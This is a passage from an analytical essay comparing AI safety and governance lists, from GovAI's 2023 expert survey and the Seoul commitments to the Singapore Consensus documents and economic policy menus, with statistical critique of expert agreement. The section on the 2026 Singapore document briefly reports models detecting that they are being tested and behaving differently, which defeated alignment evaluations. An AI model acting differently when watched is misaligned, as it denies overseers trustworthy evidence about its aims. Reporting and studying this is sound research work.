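| Notify other AI companies before releasing a powerful model | 42% | 13% | 29% | 16% | 0.44 |
| Don't release a model much more capable than any existing one | 57% | 16% | 16% | 11% | 0.64 |
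| Let researchers from rival companies examine a powerful model before release | 59% | 15% | 8% | 18% | 0.72 |
| Notify people whom a powerful model will harm before releasing it | 56% | 6% | 17% | 22% | 0.89 |
| Notify a government body before releasing a powerful model | 73% | 10% | 12% | 6% | 0.90 |

Notifying other companies was the only one of the 50 practices without majority support, though supporters still outnumbered opponents by 16 to 5. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have considered it impractical rather than undesirable. The table omits the proposal to release models for anyone to download and alter only after showing that doing so is safe enough, because 84 per cent of respondents agreed with it. But 14 per cent disagreed, one of the highest shares in the survey.

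Four of the five practices in the table require a company to share information or access with outsiders, which could explain their weaker support. However, almost everyone favoured outside audits and red teaming, which also let outsiders examine a model. The difference may be that a company usually hires its own auditors and can bind them to secrecy, but has much less control over what a rival or a government does with advance notice.

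### Differences between groups

Schuett and colleagues report that company employees agreed with the practices more strongly on average (1.54) than people from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). They found both gaps statistically significant and concluded that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more.

The detailed results in the appendix do not support this ordering, so it is doubtful that company employees were more supportive than academics. A simple mean of the 50 averages in the appendix is about 1.42 for company employees, 1.34 for civil society and 1.45 for academics. The appendix covers 11 academics and the main text mentions 13, but the other two would have had to disagree with the statements on balance to bring the average down to 1.16.

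The differences on individual practices show more about what each group wanted, although none was statistically significant in such a small sample. Company employees scored notifying a government before release at 0.55, compared with 1.45 for academics and 1.00 for civil society. They scored registering large training runs with a government at 0.87, compared with 1.64 for academics. They scored pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities at 1.36, compared with 1.91 for each of the other groups.

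The pattern was reversed for inspection by rival companies, which company employees rated 1.22, academics 0.33 and civil society 0.17. Employees may have found it easier to imagine experts at another company doing the work well, or they may have preferred industry colleagues to officials. Respondents had no chance to give reasons.

When Schuett and colleagues asked which practices were missing, respondents proposed another 50. Only two of these came from more than one person, an internal review board and a "merge and assist" clause, under which a company promises to stop competing with a rival that is close to building AGI safely and start helping it. Other suggestions included whistleblower protection, a limit on model size and a plan for switching to narrower AI products if AGI could not be made safe.

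The researchers also held a workshop on 5 May 2023, where 21 people discussed obstacles to these practices. A company might give up some profit for safety only if its competitors did the same. It might fear that antitrust authorities would object to cooperation between companies, the problem Muehlhauser's ninth idea was meant to solve. It might also worry that a written risk assessment could be used against it in court. These obstacles didn't come up in the survey, where respondents could agree with a statement without having to act on it.

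### What the companies signed

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced safety commitments that a group of AI companies had accepted at the Seoul summit. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) put the number of companies at 16. They included Google, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu, according to Tech Monitor. The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that more had joined by February 2025.

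The companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would judge the risks of new and powerful models, and to stop work on any product whose risks they could not reduce enough. They also promised to invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased models, encourage outsiders to report weaknesses, help users recognise AI-generated images and sound, and publicly describe what their models could and could not do.

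These promises leave the companies considerable discretion. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) quotes the commitment to assess risks throughout a model's life, including "as appropriate, before and during training", so a company can decide for itself when an early assessment is appropriate. The companies also promised to be open about how they implement the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. Under the commitments, they should still share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

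GovAI's statement on publishing internal risk assessments contained a very similar exception, and 87 per cent of those who responded to the statement agreed with it. The exception probably helped attract support in both cases. It makes sense for a document that explains how to make a weapon, but a company could also use it to withhold an embarrassing result.

A company's signature is stronger evidence of willingness than an anonymous survey answer, because journalists and officials can later check whether the company kept its promise. For example, four developers had agreed at an earlier summit to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. At the time of the Seoul commitments, Computer Weekly cited a report that three of them had not yet provided access. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had chaired a scientific report on AI safety for the summit, welcomed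 the Seoul commitments but told Tech Monitor that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

### Research priorities from Singapore

Governments and rival companies may find it easier to agree on what scientists should study than on what companies must do. In April 2025 Singapore hosted a conference to identify research they could agree on. Dawn Song, Yoshua Bengio and six other researchers prepared a draft of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). They took proposals from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, and from earlier agendas by companies, government institutes and academics.

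More than 100 participants from 11 countries received the draft. Some worked for competing companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and others for universities in China and the United States. They commented in writing and in person, and the drafters revised the text over several rounds to cover points of "broad consensus". The participants did not speak for their employers. The final document therefore records what a diverse group could accept after discussion, but it has no figures like GovAI's showing how many people favoured each item or how strongly.

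The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025) excludes policy research, which leaves out many of the questions its participants were most likely to disagree on. It divides the remaining research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. It stresses that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety.

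A second conference followed in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. A steering committee of 14 supervised *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Such a list can change quickly. In 2025, research on making society more resilient was part of the section on control. The 2026 version makes it a separate fourth area, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

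Part of the reason is the spread of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The 2026 document estimates that they are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the capability. Developers cannot recall these models after release, and users can often remove their safeguards. The committee therefore wanted research on filtering dangerous material out of training data and, in case prevention fails, on repairing critical software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

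The section on testing also changed. Almost everyone in GovAI's survey had supported dangerous capability evaluations, but by 2026 some models could detect when they were being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was probably being evaluated. Apollo concluded that its tests could not reliably show how well the model's aims matched its developer's intentions. The participants still wanted such tests, but now prioritised making them harder for a model to recognise.

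A companion report covers AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, for example by running programs or sending messages. It sets out ten principles, including giving an agent only the access it needs, making its actions traceable, and ensuring that people can interrupt it. According to the report, the principles are not equally mature. Some come with tools that companies can already use, while researchers are still working out how to keep groups of agents stable.

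The committee also wrote that better methods would not be enough without stronger incentives to use them. Companies could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. On sexual images of children, for instance, the science is comparatively mature, and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. In such cases, more research would do less good than a rule or lawsuit that made companies use existing methods.

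### How the lists compare

The table sets out how people made each of these lists.

| List | Who chose the items | Who responded | What agreement meant | Was there a question about possible harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MichaelA and MaxRa, survey of 2022 | Researchers at Rethink Priorities | 107 of 229 people | A favourable view of funding the goal | Not a separate one, but respondents could object to the funding |
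| Muehlhauser, 2023 | One grantmaker, using other people's ideas | No survey | A guess that the policy would reduce existential risk on average | He raised it himself and warned that any of the policies might do net harm |
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | Researchers at GovAI | 51 of 92 experts | A view that companies should adopt the practice | No |
| *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* | Two governments announced a text that companies had accepted | 16 companies at first | A voluntary promise | Only about the risks of AI models, not of the commitments |
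| *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2025 | A committee of eight, using earlier agendas | More than 100 participants | Broad acceptance after comments on drafts | Not a separate one |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | A committee of 14 and several writers, updating the 2025 text | More than 100 participants | Broad acceptance after comments on drafts | Not a separate one |

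Muehlhauser's post, GovAI's survey, the Seoul commitments and the Singapore documents all include four kinds of measure. The first is assessing or testing powerful models for danger. The second is giving outsiders some role in finding problems, which ranges from a compulsory independent audit in Muehlhauser's list to encouraging people to report weaknesses in the Seoul text. The third is protecting models or information about them from theft. The fourth is providing a way to act on dangerous results, whether through agreed risk thresholds, a pause in development or a way to shut down a training run.

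Incident reporting appears almost as often. It is on Muehlhauser's list, 96 per cent of GovAI's respondents supported it, and the 2026 Singapore document recommends it for several dangers. The Singapore document also includes Muehlhauser's idea of building security features into chips, as a way for companies or countries to prove that they are keeping their promises without revealing trade secrets.

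Measures that would let a government refuse permission are much less common. Muehlhauser proposed licences for large groups of chips and for the most capable models. The closest item in GovAI's survey was that companies should register large training runs with a government. It had 78 per cent support, but registration alone would not let officials stop a run. The known Seoul promises leave decisions with the companies, and the Singapore drafters excluded policy research. Lists that need broad acceptance thus tend to include measures that companies can carry out themselves and omit those that would transfer power to somebody else.

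The recurrence is also weaker evidence because the lists are not fully independent. GovAI's researchers took some of their statements from company practice, and the Singapore drafters used agendas that companies had published. The computer scientist Stuart Russell responded to GovAI's survey and sat on both Singapore committees. Muehlhauser also responded to GovAI's survey, and his employer had commissioned the Rethink Priorities survey.

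### Support and claims of robustness

Most of these lists record support for practices without claiming that the practices are robustly good. Schuett and colleagues presented theirs as a foundation for standards and left how and when companies should adopt each practice to later work. They thought the abstract wording had probably increased agreement, because people could support an audit without settling who would do it or what would happen if the model failed. Muehlhauser based his list on the view that transformative AI could bring enormous benefits and that existential catastrophe is a plausible and urgent danger, so someone with a different view would have had no particular reason to accept it.

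The Singapore documents come closest to a claim of robustness. Both versions describe some safety research as an "area of mutual interest", meaning that competitors can share it because everyone gains and nobody loses much of an advantage. Their example is Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information because a crash makes people afraid to fly with either. The 2026 version adds that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what scientists learn often "serves every party at little to no competitive cost".

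The claim is that the work is robust across parties, meaning that an American company, a Chinese university and the government of Singapore should each be able to accept it as being in its own interest. The emphasis on how little the parties would give up makes this similar to the case for low-regret actions. It doesn't establish that the work would do more good than harm regardless of when powerful AI arrives or whether the main danger is misuse or loss of control.

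The claim is also more convincing for some items than for others. Companies lose little by agreeing on how to report an accident. But the same 2026 list includes harder tests of how well AI can attack computer systems, and a detailed description of one might help an attacker or a rival developer as well as a defender. The committee partly allows for this by excluding sensitive intellectual property from its claim. Whether sharing such research serves every party depends on how much detail the researchers publish and who receives it.

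## What agreement among experts does and does not show

In GovAI's 2023 survey, 50 of the 51 respondents agreed that companies building AGI should have outsiders audit their models. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues described results like this one as "overwhelming support" in *New Survey*. Such agreement does not by itself show that audits are robustly good, because experts can agree for reasons other than the merits of a practice. They may all have learned about it from the same few essays, or the statement may be so general that agreeing commits them to very little.

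### Who replied and who wrote the statements

Schuett and colleagues hand-picked 92 people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, judged by publications and jobs, and for their likely availability and willingness to take part. They acknowledge that they probably missed some leading experts, that their choice was likely biased towards people they knew, and that those who replied may have differed from those who didn't. They also invited the same people to a workshop held while the survey was open, and reminded them there to fill it in. Some may therefore have discussed the practices with the researchers before rating them.

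Even if all 41 people who did not reply had opposed audits, 50 of the 92 people surveyed, or 54 per cent, would still have supported them. The choice of those 92 is a bigger problem than the missing replies because no similar calculation can limit its effect. Schuett and colleagues suggest that future surveys include people from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety, who may know more about how inspections go wrong. *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions* (2025) gives an example of what a narrow panel can miss. Experts from eight fields discussed the risks of measures against misinformation, and only the political scientists mentioned that a measure might backfire, whereas experts from at least four fields mentioned each of the other risks.

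The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of GovAI's survey in 2025. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that both evaluators rated the paper highly and that one evaluation involved a minor conflict of interest. In the Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), the evaluator warns that safety-minded people may be over-represented, and considers this especially important because so many respondents worked for AGI companies. But working at such a company could bias answers in either direction, since an employee may care about safety and also dislike rules that slow their own work.

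*Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (Reinstein and Pacchiardi, 2025) quotes the second evaluator, who was more concerned about the statements. Some of the statements came from the companies' own practices and plans, so company employees were partly endorsing their employers. This probably explains only some of the high scores, since most respondents also supported management structures that none of the companies appeared to have.

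One evaluator also objected to the paper's conclusion that companies need to improve their risk management. The evaluator found the claim reasonable but could not see how it followed from the results. The respondents had said what companies should do, but the survey did not measure how well companies were doing it.

### Fifty-one opinions or three

The usual argument for trusting a large majority is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, and each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time in a group of three and about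 93 per cent of the time in a group of 51. But if each member is right only 40 per cent of the time, a larger group makes the majority less reliable, and in a group of 51 it is right about 7 per cent of the time.

Independence means that one expert's mistake does not make another's more likely. This is unlikely to hold in a small field. If an influential report omits a way for audits to do harm, many of its readers will overlook it.

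A simple formula shows roughly how much correlation between experts' errors matters. Suppose n experts each estimate the value of a practice, their errors all have variance σ², and any two experts' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, whereas with independent errors it would be σ²/n. Their average is therefore only as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. With 51 experts and a correlation of 0.3, this is 51/(1 + 50 × 0.3), or about 3.

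| Correlation between errors | Independent opinions that 51 experts are worth | Most that a panel of any size could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | no limit |
| 0.05 | 14.6 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The figure of 0.3 is illustrative. The survey can't be used to estimate the real correlation, because respondents would give the same answers whether they agreed about something true or shared a mistake. The formula also applies to averages of numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to answers on an agreement scale. But even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit of a large panel. At 0.3, a GovAI survey of 5,000 such people would still be worth fewer than four independent opinions.

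Experts sometimes make the same mistake about AI. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 people from outside biology with strong forecasting records, on how language models might affect the risk of an epidemic. Even with these forecasters included, most participants thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

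The organisers of a meeting can also make opinions more alike. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) summarises answers from 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk. Of these, 43 wanted more resources to prevent people from using AI to seize power. A commenter complained that the organisers had invited people who already shared a set of ideas, recommended memos in favour of that work, and then polled them. The person who ran the survey replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' own votes soon determined which memos were prominent. This is a fair answer about the memos, but the organiser accepted that the group was selected for its views, so its members' errors are unlikely to be independent.

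### What the respondents agreed to

Agreement among experts, even independent ones, supports only the claim they were asked about. Experts may agree that companies should commission outside audits without agreeing that campaigning for an audit law will help, and neither claim means that audits do more good than harm in every scenario.

Suppose an expert thinks a campaign has a 30 per cent chance of producing a good audit law, worth +10, and a 20 per cent chance of producing a law that lets companies choose lenient auditors. The second law is worth −10, because officials trust the certificates and stop looking for problems themselves. Otherwise nothing changes. The campaign costs 1 unit in every case, so its expected value is 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 0. This expert could strongly agree with GovAI's statement about audits, yet see no reason to fund the campaign and think that audits fail to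 help in some scenarios.

More specific questions seem to reduce agreement. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports whether 76 experts thought that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four large-scale risks. For outside audits before release, agreement ranged from 62 to 87 per cent, depending on the risk, compared with 98 per cent in GovAI's survey. The two surveys had different panels, which may explain part of the gap, but the 25-point range across risks comes from a single panel. Support might fall further if the questions mentioned a drawback. The Unjournal's first evaluator asked whether GovAI's respondents would still favour red teaming or audits if these significantly delayed new products.

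Experts' support for a policy can also differ from their forecast of its effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public. They asked how six policies would affect economic growth and the share of adults in the US labour force, and separately whether respondents supported each policy. The typical economist expected more generous unemployment insurance to have no effect on either measure, yet 62.3 per cent of economists supported it. Economists expected a federal job guarantee to raise labour force participation more than any other policy, but only 13.7 per cent supported it.

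These answers are consistent, since unemployment insurance is meant to protect people who lose their jobs, and a job guarantee can have costs that neither measure includes. But anyone who guessed from the level of support which policy would bring more people into the labour force would have guessed wrong.

The difference is more extreme in *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which has simulated respondents rate 20 policies in Canada's national AI strategy. For support, 99.5 per cent of ratings fell in the upper half of the scale, compared with 56.4 per cent for benefit and 35.9 per cent for effectiveness. Free introductory AI education and an AI programme for healthcare both scored 100 per cent on support, but on effectiveness the first scored 100 per cent and the second 0.6 per cent. Simulated answers are poor evidence of what Canadians think, let alone of which policies work, but they illustrate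 how a question about support can fail to distinguish policies that the same respondents rate very differently on other questions.

### Why vague items survive

A list that needs wide agreement also tends to favour items to which nobody objects. Suppose a committee circulates a draft to 50 people and removes any item that even one of them rejects. One item says that companies should allow appropriate outside scrutiny, and each reader has a 2 per cent chance of rejecting it. Another says that a government auditor must have six weeks with every new model and the power to stop its release, and each reader has a 10 per cent chance of rejecting that. If the readers decide independently, the vague item has a 36 per cent chance of surviving (0.98^50), compared with 0.5 per cent for the specific one (0.9^50). The specific item might do far more good, but the committee's rule takes no account of that.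 The Singapore drafters required only broad acceptance, so any bias of this kind in their documents would have been weaker.

Nobody could remove an item from GovAI's survey, but its abstract wording also made agreement easier. Schuett and colleagues call the high level of agreement "a feature, not a bug" because later work can supply the details. For example, respondents gave an average score of 1.6 to the statement that outside scrutiny should increase with a model's capabilities. Schuett and colleagues write that it is unclear what this would involve, but that it could mean larger red teams or more time for investigations. The statements also gave no dates, so a respondent who wanted audits immediately and one who wanted them only when AGI was close could both agree.

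Cautious wording doesn't guarantee support, however. Only one statement in the survey was softened to say that companies should "strongly consider" a practice, in this case releasing powerful models only through an online interface, which lets people use a model without downloading it. That statement scored 1.2, below the survey's average.

The missing details matter because Schuett and colleagues hope that best practices will inform technical standards and then laws. A legislator who has to settle those details can't cite the 98 per cent as support for a particular version of an audit law.

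### When agreement is better evidence

Expert opinion can still help narrow down a list, particularly when experts reject something. Suppose a panel endorses 95 per cent of good practices but also 60 per cent of harmful ones, because its members share blind spots and the statements are general. If a practice was equally likely to be good or harmful before the survey, an endorsement raises the chance that it is good from 50 to 61 per cent, while a rejection lowers it to 11 per cent. A practice that nearly all experts reject is therefore a poor candidate for a list of robustly good actions, though near-unanimous support would not be enough to include it. GovAI's respondents did not reject any of the 50 practices, so their answers gave little reason to remove any.

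Agreement also counts for more when it comes from people who would make different mistakes. If errors are correlated at 0.3, adding another 51 people from the same circles would raise the value of GovAI's panel from 3.2 independent opinions to 3.3. If the additional 51 instead came from another field, with errors correlated at 0.3 among themselves but unrelated to those of the first group, the two groups together would be worth 6.4 independent opinions.

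Support for a measure is more convincing when it comes from people who stand to lose by it. Company employees in GovAI's survey favoured pausing development if dangerous capabilities were discovered, though less strongly than the other groups did. A pause would be costly for their employers, so self-interest probably doesn't explain their support. But a measure can benefit those it appears to hurt. A large company may welcome an expensive audit rule that its smaller rivals can't afford, and its support would then be weak evidence that the rule improves safety.

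### What a better survey would ask

A survey designed to find robustly good actions would ask more about each one. For outside audits, the questions might be:

- How likely is it that audits would do more good than harm, compared with what would happen without them?
- By how much would they change the chance of a specified harm by a specified year?
- What would have to be true for them to make things worse, and how likely is that?
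- How would these answers change if AGI arrived in five years or in thirty, or if the main danger were misuse or loss of control?

The researchers would then report the results separately for people with different worldviews, because an average can hide a disagreement. In the 2026 summit survey, respondents said whether people working on existential risk should devote more or fewer resources to the danger of AI systems themselves taking control. The average answer was close to neutral, at −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2, but respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The question may also have been ambiguous. A commenter suspected that some respondents had assumed a fixed total, so that more for one danger meant less for another, while others had voted to increase everything.

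In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts judged 24 risks in two scenarios. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if organisations and governments continued as usual. With a set of "pragmatic mitigations" in place, the number fell to five. The difference gives some idea of how much the experts expected the mitigations to help, but only as a set, so some of them could be useless or harmful. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts see each other's ratings and reasons between rounds and can revise their own answers. This can correct misunderstandings, but it can also spread a persuasive mistake.

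Williams and colleagues asked experts about more specific safeguards. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent a year, and at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. These answers indicate the direction and size of the safeguards' expected effect under a stated condition, but a median can't show whether a minority of experts expected them to do harm.

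The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger and colleagues, comes closest to the survey described above, though it covers economic policies rather than AI safety measures. The researchers asked about each policy separately, both under respondents' own expectations and in a scenario of rapid AI progress, and compared several groups. Retraining for displaced workers did well throughout. Economists expected it to raise labour-force participation by 0.5 percentage points by 2030, and by 1 point if AI progress was rapid. It was also broadly popular with the other groups. Some economists still doubted that labour-market policies could keep up with rapid automation.

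The respondents estimated each policy's effects without considering the political conditions under which it might pass, and separately estimated its chance of adoption. Economists gave retraining only a 10 per cent chance of adoption by the end of 2026. A funder deciding whether to campaign for retraining would need to know its estimated effects, its chance of adoption, and how much the campaign would be likely to change that chance.

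Researchers will eventually be able to check which group forecast economic growth most accurately. Forecasts of a policy's effect are much harder to check, because if the United States adopts the retraining programme, nobody will observe what would have happened to the same workers without it.

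## Claims that some AI policies are good on every view, 2025 to 2026

GovAI asked experts in a survey which practices they supported, but not whether those practices would still help if the experts were wrong about AI. In 2025 and 2026, several groups claimed that their own policies would help even if some of their assumptions were wrong. Some groups wanted policies that would work under opposing worldviews, others wanted policies that would work at different speeds of AI progress, and a group of lawyers wanted to keep choices open until governments knew more.

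### A normal technology or a superintelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, with people in control throughout. They contrast this with the view that AI may become a superintelligence nobody can control, and doubt that policymakers can find a compromise between the two. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, the same limits would concentrate power and leave many products dependent on one model, so a single flaw would expose them all.

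Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual solution of weighing each outcome by its probability. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the cards, but for AI catastrophes there is neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. They therefore ask for robust policies, meaning ones that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their main assumptions are false. They also want governments to avoid restrictions on freedom that people can reasonably reject.

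Their own strategy is resilience, which means acting in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They sort the measures into four groups:

- Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- Building the ability to respond, through research on AI risks, transparency rules, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public education about AI.
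- Early warning systems, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, reports of harmful incidents, and help for defenders, such as software developers, who want to use AI.
- More competition, including open releases of models, wide access to AI for defence, and several regulators in place of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" and concede that the measures in the fourth might make a superintelligence harder to control. They argue that the first three groups help on either view of AI, but they do not estimate what any of the measures would cost, so they do not show that benefits exceed costs in every scenario.

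They still recommend the fourth group, cautiously and with a readiness to change course. This is hard to reconcile with their own principle. They reject limits on the spread of AI partly because limits would do harm if AI is normal, yet they accept open releases, which could do harm if it isn't and which a government can't recall if it changes its mind. They also argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, that enforcement would become more intrusive as training costs fall, and that limits would leave only a few companies' researchers with the access that safety work requires. If all of this is right, limits are bad policy on both views. But people who expect superintelligence dispute it, so the choice between spreading AI and restricting it still depends on whose worldview is correct.

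### What both camps signed

The best-known statement of the opposing view is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the same group, AI Futures Project, argues against six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including the claim that people can control AI without first aligning it (making it share their aims). Narayanan and Kapoor devoted a section of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) to why a "middle ground" with *AI 2027* was hard to find.

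Two months after that guide, people from both camps published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It lists eleven points of agreement, six of them about policy. The statement came from a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. "Strong AGI" in the table means systems that can do almost everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply.

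| Subject | What both sides accepted | What they still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, so fund research and treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would be enough for strong AGI |
| Critical systems | Current AI must not have autonomous control of, for instance, nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions | The *AI 2027* side might hand over some decisions later, after rigorous proof of safety |
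| Transparency | Compulsory disclosure of safety measures, regular independent audits, and protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers | Nothing stated |
| Government | Technical staff who can track and test AI | Nothing stated |
| Use of AI in the economy | Generally good, though not as fast as possible | Nothing stated |
| Rapid progress in secret | Dangerous, so information about capabilities and incidents should reach the public quickly | Whether automated research would cause rapid progress at all |

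The signatories left out open-weight models, licences, export controls and a pause in development. Narayanan and Kapoor had placed open models in their fourth group and had argued against licences and export controls, so the two worldviews disagree on these issues. The signatories also did not say what a government should do if an audit finds a dangerous model. Both sides could accept measures that produce information and expertise, but they did not address who may build what.

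Even so, the two camps would probably make different mistakes, so their agreement is better evidence than agreement within a like-minded panel. But the signatories go too far in claiming that many of these actions are sensible "in any possible future world". All of them thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and the three signatories who worked on *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. They also agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until then. The two camps therefore expect much the same events over the next few years, so it is not surprising that they favour much the same policies. Asking both sides what to do once a model could automate most AI research would be a harder test.

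There are also worldviews beyond these two. *AI is not normal technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right for the opposite reason. It says that because AI is not normal, the United States must not slow down its defences and the West must keep control of the technology's direction. Someone with this view could welcome AI for defenders but object to some forms of the international cooperation that Narayanan and Kapoor count as no-regret.

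### Menus sorted by scenario

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) matched nine ideas from economists and policy researchers to the speed of change. Four were for nearly all scenarios: grants to employers who train workers, tax breaks for retraining, closing corporate tax loopholes, and faster permits for data centres and power lines. Aid for displaced workers and taxes on AI use were for moderate disruption. State investment funds with stakes in AI, value-added taxes and new taxes on business wealth were for rapid disruption. Anthropic attributed the claim of robustness to the ideas' advocates and noted that the proposals were not necessarily its own positions, though it has long campaigned for faster permits.

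Anthropic's economic scenarios differ only in how badly AI disrupts work and wages. Faster permits may be good policy in all of them, since new power lines are useful whether AI advances slowly or quickly. But faster permits are not good on every view. Someone who fears losing control of AI would expect more data centres to leave less time for safety research. Muehlhauser stopped favouring subsidies for chip factories for a similar reason. Others would object to shorter environmental reviews because of their values.

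*Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework* (June 2026) arranges the company's own recommendations in three tiers, for unemployment of about 5 per cent, about 10 per cent, and above historical peaks. The first tier contains steps that Anthropic considers sensible now in almost any scenario. But Anthropic also warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make matters worse if demand for human labour fell permanently, because they would tie income more closely to having a job. In that case it expects to phase out some tools from the first two tiers. Tax credits for companies that keep their workers seem to be one such tool. They could help people through two bad years, but if the fall in demand were permanent, they could keep people in jobs that have no future.

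The evidence for other first-tier measures is mixed too. Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take one that pays less. It raised employment in an American study, but Anthropic describes the results from Canada and Germany as less encouraging. The framework would also give Americans investment accounts, whose value depends heavily on when the disruption comes. At 5 per cent a year, $1,000 grows to $1,158 in three years and to $4,322 in thirty. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term.

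The best no-regret candidate in the framework is repairing the computer systems that pay unemployment benefits. During the pandemic, many American states' systems took months to deliver emergency support and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Better systems would help in any ordinary recession, just as repairing leaky pipes saves water whether or not the climate changes.

Officials using such a menu must also recognise which scenario they are in. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* (2026) describes modest, substantial and extreme effects by 2030. In the extreme case, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), GDP is 32 per cent larger, unemployment is nearly 12 per cent, and workers' share of income has fallen from 60 to 45 per cent. Officials who looked only at unemployment would place this case in the middle tier,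 with a severe recession, even though workers would have lost a quarter of their share. Anthropic advises governments to watch wages and labour's share too, but its primary measure is unemployment.

### What rival proposals have in common

*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Mina Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares five published American proposals for governing AI to find common ground. The proposals came from OpenAI, a coalition of civil society groups, a group of academics, the California legislature and members of Congress. For each one, the report examines why, what and how to govern, who should do it, and what would have to be true for the proposal to succeed.

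Most of the proposals depended on skilled people and on agreed processes for managing AI, but they differed on which techniques reduce the risks. Mina Narayanan and colleagues advise policymakers to invest in those shared needs, which lets them act now and choose between the proposals later.

Suppose each of the five proposals has an 8 per cent chance of adoption, and no more than one can pass. Recruiting experts costs 2 units and is worth 10 if any of the proposals passes, so its expected value is 0.4 × 10 − 2, or +2. Preparing something that only one proposal needs, with the same cost and benefit, has an expected value of 0.08 × 10 − 2, or −1.2. Recruitment is the better choice, but it loses 2 units in the 60 per cent of cases where nothing passes, so it is low-regret at most. The proposals' shared assumption is also a weakness, because several would fail together if the government couldn't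 hire capable people.

The choice of sample made this result more likely. The researchers looked for concrete plans to govern AI, mostly at the frontier, so they had no reason to include anyone who thinks new rules are unnecessary. They also left out the question of when to govern, because the proposals rarely discussed it.

### Radical optionality

Timing is the main concern of two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid heavy rules for now and to build up quickly what they would need to regulate well later. Their argument has four premises:

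1. Transformative AI may well arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it.
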